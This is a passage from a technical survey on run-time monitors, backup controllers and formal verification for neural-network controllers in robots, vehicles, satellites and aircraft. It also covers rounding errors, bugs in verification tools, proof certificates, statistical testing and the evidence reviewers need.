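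This monitor tests the current state, although the guarantee requires it to test the next one. Nesti and colleagues left out predicting the next state because time was short and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recovery region. The omission caused no failure in their experiments, and the backup also recovered in simulations that started at the ellipsoid's edge and varied the model's parameters by 5%. These results are good evidence but not a proof. The slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 milliseconds, nearly the full control period of 4 milliseconds.

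In the second test, a network trained by reinforcement learning drove a real rover along a 20-metre corridor. The monitor used laser distance readings, not the camera, and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second, and one in the inner zone stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. Only the stop is a true change of controller, since the speed limits correct individual actions.

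The network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, so in ordinary runs the monitor could affect it only by ordering a stop. The speed limits mattered in a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's commands, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The team set the zones by experiment rather than proof. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover too often in a corridor about 2 metres wide.

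### Several backups and a region built at run time

Jäger and colleagues tried to give the learned controller more freedom without a monitor that needs more computation. Their robot, designed for tasks such as parcel delivery, must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. How well a backup can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a single region of recoverable states valid for every bend would be small. They therefore computed a separate region for each range of curvature. The monitor estimates the curvature ahead and accepts only states in all the regions for that stretch of path.

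The proof for each region relies on a core, a set of states from which the backup returns to the path whatever the curvature. For every other state in the region, a Taylor-model calculation must show that the robot stays within the 1-metre limit and reaches the core within 3.5 seconds. These calculations took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop.

The two backups use the same path-following method with different settings. The one that aims for 1 metre per second can recover from more states, while the one that aims for 1.5 metres per second recovers faster. The learned controller may act if either backup could recover from the predicted state. To prevent rapid switching between the backups after a takeover, the monitor may change from the slower-recovering one to the faster one but not back. The learned controller regains control in the core region.

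In simulations that used the same equations as the proofs, the team reversed the steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs. Predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within its limit every time. With both backups available, one took over at an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single backups, so having both gave the robot only modestly more freedom.

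Predicting only one step ahead was far from enough on the physical robot. The table combines the results of the tests on circular paths, in which the team again injected steering faults.

| Steps predicted | Takeovers by a backup | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

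The proofs leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for these effects, but the team determined only by testing that 15 steps were needed. All three violations at ten steps occurred with both backups enabled. The extra freedom of having two backups apparently reduced the margin available to absorb the model's errors.

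The final test, on an urban track, used 12 steps and a neural network trained by imitating a human driver rather than by reinforcement learning. In three runs, the backups took over about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Across the circular tests, the monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds to decide, and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

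### Simplex for perception

In the original architecture, information flows only from the learned controller to the monitor. *Neural Simplex* (2020) let the safe controller pass limited information back to the learned one, to reduce unnecessary takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends two-way communication to perception, where the danger is that a self-driving car's neural network misses an obstacle.

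They build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which runs a conventional laser-based detector beside the network. A geometric proof guarantees that the detector finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a halt. But this layer has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path.

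Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the network's lane estimates. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use a learned output only if that output neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. If it fed the detector, a single fault could cause errors in both the network and the safety layer.

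In simulation, the team made the network miss a parked obstacle in a neighbouring lane. Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs and the new design in seven of ten, with no collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time with the unguarded network and always stopped safely with either guarded design. In a separate simulator, the safety layer first reported the missed obstacle to the planner so that it could find a new route. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs.

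The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and assumes that the lane estimates are correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But by their own formulas, the new design carries more risk than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection both fail, because a wrong lane estimate can cause the safety layer to ignore a real danger. In their driving tests, one network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections, so a single fault, such as a misread camera image, could plausibly affect both.

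### Use on real spacecraft and aircraft

The clearest case in orbit is InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained by reinforcement learning turned it to a chosen orientation on 30 October 2025. The network controlled three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite the opposite way when they speed up. It brought the satellite within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four minutes.

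A monitor called the Safety Cage ran alongside. In its later settings, it limited the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees per second per axis, two of the wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute and the third to 700, and the wheels' acceleration to 100 revolutions per minute per second. It also limited experiments to 15 minutes. Rapid rotation could strain the antennas and disrupt communication. Based on the satellite's published dimensions, taking a wheel from rest to its speed limit produces a rotation of about 12 degrees per second on two axes but 24 on the third, so the wheel speed limits alone would not have kept rotation within 20 degrees per second on every axis.

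If InnoCube exceeded a limit, the software would disable the network and send no further commands until an operator reset the system. Doing nothing is an acceptable backup here because the solar panels supply enough power even while the satellite tumbles. The network was originally trained without a limit on rotation speed. The team later retrained it with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second, so that the satellite would stay well within the software's limits.

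Hobbs and colleagues tested another learned controller on a larger satellite. It chose where to point a sensor while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away. The team left the results for its run-time guardrail to later work, so the flight shows only that the policy itself obeyed the limit. A separate statistical monitor, run on the flight data, detected trouble from about 900 seconds, before the sensor drifted more than 30 degrees from its target at about 1,250 seconds. Such a warning could leave time to switch controllers, but it is not backed by a proof.

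In similar work, *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used drones in place of spacecraft. Learned controllers performed an inspection task while a run-time module enforced limits on position and velocity.

For full-size aircraft, the strongest published test of a guard had a human at the controls. Singletary and colleagues installed theirs on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. The guard enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and the permitted flying area. Instead of switching abruptly, it mixed the pilot's command with the backup's:

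command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup,

with λ rising from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approached the edge of the recoverable states. The limits held in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A learned agent has flown the same aircraft against simulated opponents, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), but that was a separate programme.

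In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (2022) planned to have a learned autopilot fly in formation while a run-time module prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a set area. A human safety pilot would also be ready to take over at any time.

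## Testing the assumptions a proof rests on

The robot's corrected policy commands min(d, 1) − 0.1 metres. The robot never passes the wall as long as drift stays within 0.1 metres and the sensor reads the distance exactly. If the real floor is more slippery than the one the engineer measured, and drift can reach 0.15 metres, the robot can pass the wall. From half a metre away, the policy commands 0.4 metres, and the worst drift takes the robot 5 centimetres past the wall (0.5 − 0.4 − 0.15 = −0.05). A sensor that reads 5 centimetres too long has the same effect, even with the original drift. The policy receives 0.55 and commands 0.45, and the worst drift again takes the robot to −0.05. The proof is valid in both cases, but one of its assumptions is false.

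### Comparing the model with recorded behaviour

Engineers can look for false assumptions by checking whether the model could have produced the machine's recorded behaviour, a check known as *conformance* testing. For each step in the robot's log, the drift must have been

w = d′ − d + u.

If the robot was at 3 metres, received a command of 0.9 and ended at 1.97, then w was −0.13, so this one step shows that the bound of 0.1 on the size of w is false.

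The calculation needs more accurate measurements than the robot's own sensor provides. If each reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.1, so the true drift could have been anywhere from −0.23 to −0.03 metres. An external tracking system would be accurate enough.

A single recorded violation disproves a bound, but a log with no violations doesn't prove that the bound always holds. Suppose the drift stayed within 0.1 metres in all of 10,000 recorded steps. If the steps were independent and typical of later use, the engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of steps exceed the bound. At a rate of 0.03%, a run of 1,000 steps would have a 26% chance of containing at least one violation. Neighbouring steps are also rarely independent, since a wet patch affects several in a row. Ten thousand steps on a dry floor provide little evidence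 about a wet one, so it makes sense to record the robot in the conditions where the model is most likely to be wrong, such as on a wet floor, with a heavy load or with worn tyres.

A machine can behave very differently from its model. Jäger and colleagues' path-following robot stayed within its 1-metre limit in simulation but strayed more than 11 metres in reality.

Zheng and colleagues recommend giving each learned component a written contract that lists the conditions it relies on, such as sensor quality, response time and operating environment. If a condition fails, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded instead of passing on a value that may be wrong. For the robot, the contract would include the drift bound and the sensor's accuracy, and a conformance test would check both.

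### The cost of wider bounds

The simplest remedy for a doubtful bound is to prove safety for a larger one. The policy u = min(d, 1) − 0.15 is safe for drift of up to 0.15 metres. But without drift, it takes 12 steps instead of 11 to cover the last 10 metres, and it settles 0.15 metres from the wall instead of 0.1. Allowing for the sensor error as well raises both the offset and the resting distance to 0.2 metres. The larger offset slows the robot and keeps it farther from the wall on every run, even when the floor is dry and the sensor is accurate.

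If the wider bound exceeds the 0.2 metres the robot can retreat per step, no proof is possible, and the engineer has to change the robot or restrict where it operates.

### Detecting a wrong model during operation

A *model monitor* performs the conformance check while the system runs. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) applies this check to several candidate models. Engineers prepare the models in advance, using changes that preserve the safety proof, and the running system rejects any model that its observations contradict.

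Suppose the wall robot's floor slopes, but nobody knows which way. If it slopes towards the wall, drift lies between −0.15 and 0.05, and if it slopes away, drift lies between −0.05 and 0.15. The robot must at first allow for a drift of −0.15. Once the monitor observes a drift of 0.08, it can rule out a slope towards the wall, and the policy's offset can safely fall from 0.15 to 0.05 metres.

This works only if the candidate models make different predictions. A drift of 0.02 is possible whether the bound is 0.1 or 0.15, so no number of steps with drift that small can rule out the wider bound. The true behaviour also has to fit at least one of the models.

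A monitor detects an excessive drift only after it has happened, so its warning can come too late. The first drift of −0.15 could push the robot into the wall. An alarm at 0.08 metres would often give earlier warning, but it would also cause more false alarms. A backup controller that responds to the alarm needs a proof with a wider drift bound than the policy's, because if both proofs use the same bound, both guarantees fail at the same moment.

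Many verifiers require the environment's equations and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. *RAVE* adds two approximation strategies to existing verifiers so that they can handle unknown equations and policies that choose partly at random. In experiments on three tasks, the method provided a safety guarantee while the agent continued to perform its task. However, finite data cannot rule out unobserved transitions, so such a guarantee still needs an assumption about how far the approximation can be from the environment's true behavior.

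### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the processor that runs the policy rounds the result of each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic its output never falls as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, so the same weights can produce different outputs on different hardware.

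An error of this size would move the wall robot by far less than a millimetre, and a small safety margin would cover it. The error matters more for a policy that scores several actions and takes the one with the highest score. If "brake" and "advance" have almost equal scores, rounding can reverse their order.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured this effect in image classifiers, which choose the class with the highest score. The verifier calculates how quickly the scores can change, then certifies that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter its class. It uses exact arithmetic, and its code has a formal proof of correctness. Even so, Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested when they ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

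These failures involved tiny changes, with a total size between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some devices use to save time and memory, the changes were larger, between about 0.0004 and 0.009. A search starting from ordinary test images found no false certificate for changes of the usual test sizes, 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while the verifier's exact calculation stayed almost the same. This made at least 24 of 9,549 certificates false on a network that recognises handwritten digits, and at least 370 (7.9%) false on a network for colour photographs. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, also used manipulated networks and found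 that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for networks as deployed. Rounding is therefore a greater concern when the weights come from an untrusted supplier or the processor uses few digits.

To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it could move the scores anywhere in the region and requires a correspondingly larger gap between the best score and the rest. This takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of the networks. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not.

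Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small neural network programs whose correct answers they knew. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so they are not yet a practical alternative.

### Bugs in verification tools

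Ladner and colleagues report that eight tools gave wrong or unsupported answers in the 2026 competition. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955, NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the other five gave between 1 and 14 each.

These figures may undercount errors. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false "safe" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the wrong answer earns full points.

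Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *SoundnessBench* by planting the counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and made those inputs hard to find with the usual search methods. This produced 206 hidden counterexamples. Three established tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly declared some of the cases safe. For one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each declared all nine cases safe when they split on the network's units.

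Both tools had the same bug because they used the same library to compute bounds. The library assumed that the small image patches averaged by one type of layer always lay side by side without overlapping. Its developers have since corrected the error. An engineer who confirmed one tool's result with the other would have gained false confidence, so a second verifier is most useful if it shares no code with the first.

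### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can support a "safe" answer with a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. The earlier proof showed that the robot's original policy never commands more than 1 metre at distances between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Its certificate would contain two branches, d ≤ 1 and d ≥ 1, each with the conditions that contradict u > 1.

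The checker confirms that the branches cover every distance and that the listed conditions contradict each other, but it does not have to work out how to split the problem. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces a plain contradiction. Each branch can therefore end with a list of weights, and the checker only has to compute the weighted sum.

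*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a checker, which goes through the branches one at a time and avoids division, which often causes numerical problems. If a rounding error made the verifier wrongly report "safe", the sum at the end of some branch fails the check and the checker warns the user.

The engineer then has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language whose built-in theorem prover made it possible to prove the checker's code correct.

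Certificates can be extremely large because a hard query may need very many branches. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that the final proof does not use. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. Few verifiers produce certificates so far, though the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually.

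Some researchers verify parts of the verifier instead. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automated the proof that a verifier's method of computing bounds is sound for every network it could receive. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, proved that the part of the tool VeRAPAk that divides the input space is correct and always finishes. Their proof covers a formal model of the code, so they also ran the Python program on large numbers of generated inputs to look for differences from the model.

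None of these methods would have caught the wrongly encoded property in the whiRL work on Aurora, because even a perfect checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong property.

### What testing can establish without a proof

When a policy is too large to verify, or nobody has a reliable model, independent test runs can still limit how often it fails. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

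p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 100 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 4,740 runs if one of them fails. The simulated humanoid falls in about one in 110,000 episodes, and showing that a failure rate is lower than that would take roughly 330,000 clean episodes.

The calculation assumes that the engineer chose the number of runs in advance and drew the starting conditions at random from those the system will meet in service. It also assumes that the policy stays the same, so a team that retrains it after a failure must restart the count. Because the steps within a run depend on each other, a run of 1,000 steps counts as one test, not 1,000.

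A directed search can find failures much sooner. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines such a search with model checking. The method groups similar states from recorded runs into a graph and labels each group in words, such as "near the start" or "very close to risk area". The model checker Storm then looks for a path through the graph to an unsafe state. The labels along that path help an engineer see where the policy goes wrong.

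Storm found only 5 to 11 violations per task, because the graph includes only what the recorded runs contained. The search starts from states with a high estimated risk and shifts them towards situations that are rare in the recordings. Limited to 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a second navigation task.

These counts may overstate the number of real failures. The published algorithm records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, even if the agent does not crash. It also alters states directly, which could produce situations the agent would never reach. An engineer should therefore replay each case from a realistic start before treating it as a real failure.

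Le and colleagues then added a shield that switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, the model checker Storm no longer found any violations in the two navigation tasks, but the search still found 63 in one and 57 in the other.

The method has a statistical guarantee that its probability of missing an existing violation is at most a chosen value. This guarantee assumes that the graph covers all possible behaviour or flags the places where it might not, that the risk estimates are accurate in every state, and that the method reliably recognises unfamiliar situations. The first assumption is doubtful because the graph preserved the policy's actual choice of action in only 51% of its groups in the maze, and in only 37% in a task of giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients.

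### Estimating reliability from partial proofs

Verification can still be useful when it succeeds for only some starting conditions. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the possible starting states into regions, verify the policy from each region, and weight each result by how often the system starts there:

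failure probability = Σ G(C) × (1 − probability of safety from C), summed over all regions C,

where G(C) is the probability of starting in region C. Suppose 90% of missions start in regions from which a verifier has proved the policy safe, and it returned "unknown" for the rest. If all the unresolved missions failed, the failure probability would be 10%, so the true figure cannot be higher, provided that the model and the starting probabilities are right.

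Dong and colleagues applied this to an underwater robot that steers itself into a docking cage. They tested 500 starting states from a real water tank, each with a small region around it to allow for sensor error. The estimate was more pessimistic than one from ordinary simulation, since a region counts as unsafe if any part of its reachable set touches the cage. Some of the pessimism reflected real risk, because training had rewarded fast docking and not caution, but over-approximation also contributed. The original version of the verifier POLAR classified almost every region as unsafe, so the team first had to make it more precise, which also reduced the average computing time from 129 seconds to 6.7.

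Such an estimate therefore depends on the precision of the verifier as well as the safety of the policy. Each regional result is a proof, but the overall figure is statistical because the 500 regions are a sample. To avoid damaging the physical robot, the team ran it only from starting points that had passed verification, so the physical tests could not show how many of the rejected starts were actually dangerous.

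### Evidence for a reviewer

A reviewer who is told only that a policy is "verified" cannot know which of these problems the engineer has dealt with. The table lists what the reviewer needs to judge a proof, with the robot's corrected policy as an example.

| Evidence | What to provide | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The exact formula, with a plain explanation | d ≥ 0 at every step, where d is the true distance |
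| Model | Equations, timing and anything left out | d′ = d − u + w; ignores motion between steps |
| Bounds | Each limit and the measurements behind it | Drift within 0.1 m; sensor exact; logs from each type of floor |
| Exact weights | The deployed file, its number format and the target hardware | Output bias of −0.1, stored in 32 bits |
| Tool and version | Settings, known bugs and any proof certificate | Verifier release, query file and checker output |
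| Coverage | Starting states, time horizon and type of guarantee | Every start from 0 to 10 m, with no time limit |
| Unresolved cases | Every timeout and "unknown", with how often each case occurs in use | None |

In this example, a reviewer can find the fault in the entry for the bounds, which reads "sensor exact". The policy has no safety margin, so any overestimate of the distance could cause a collision.

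The tool's version matters because of bugs like the one in the shared library. If a network contains the affected type of layer, engineers need to repeat any proof that relied on the old version. For coverage, engineers should state whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, a distinction Marzari and colleagues use to classify verification methods. Unresolved cases belong in the report even if testing found no failure in them. At the Applied Physics Laboratory, verification succeeded for only about 12% of the critical situations, and a reviewer would need to know what protects the aircraft in the rest.

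Zheng and colleagues recommend updating contracts along with the model, training data, operating conditions and evidence from use. For example, if the robot's service log shows a drift of 0.13 metres, the proof for 0.1 metres no longer supports keeping the robot in operation, even though neither the policy nor the proof has changed.

Aviation regulators ask for some of the same evidence. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to verify the trained model again in the form that will run on the aircraft, which would help to expose rounding problems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, and a proof about fixed weights suits only the first kind.

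The 2021 edition of the ASTM F3269 standard uses the run-time approach, with a monitor and a recovery function arranged much as in the Simplex architecture. When such a system includes a learned policy, the reviewer would need the evidence in the table mainly for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, including the sensor errors and delays that their proofs allow.
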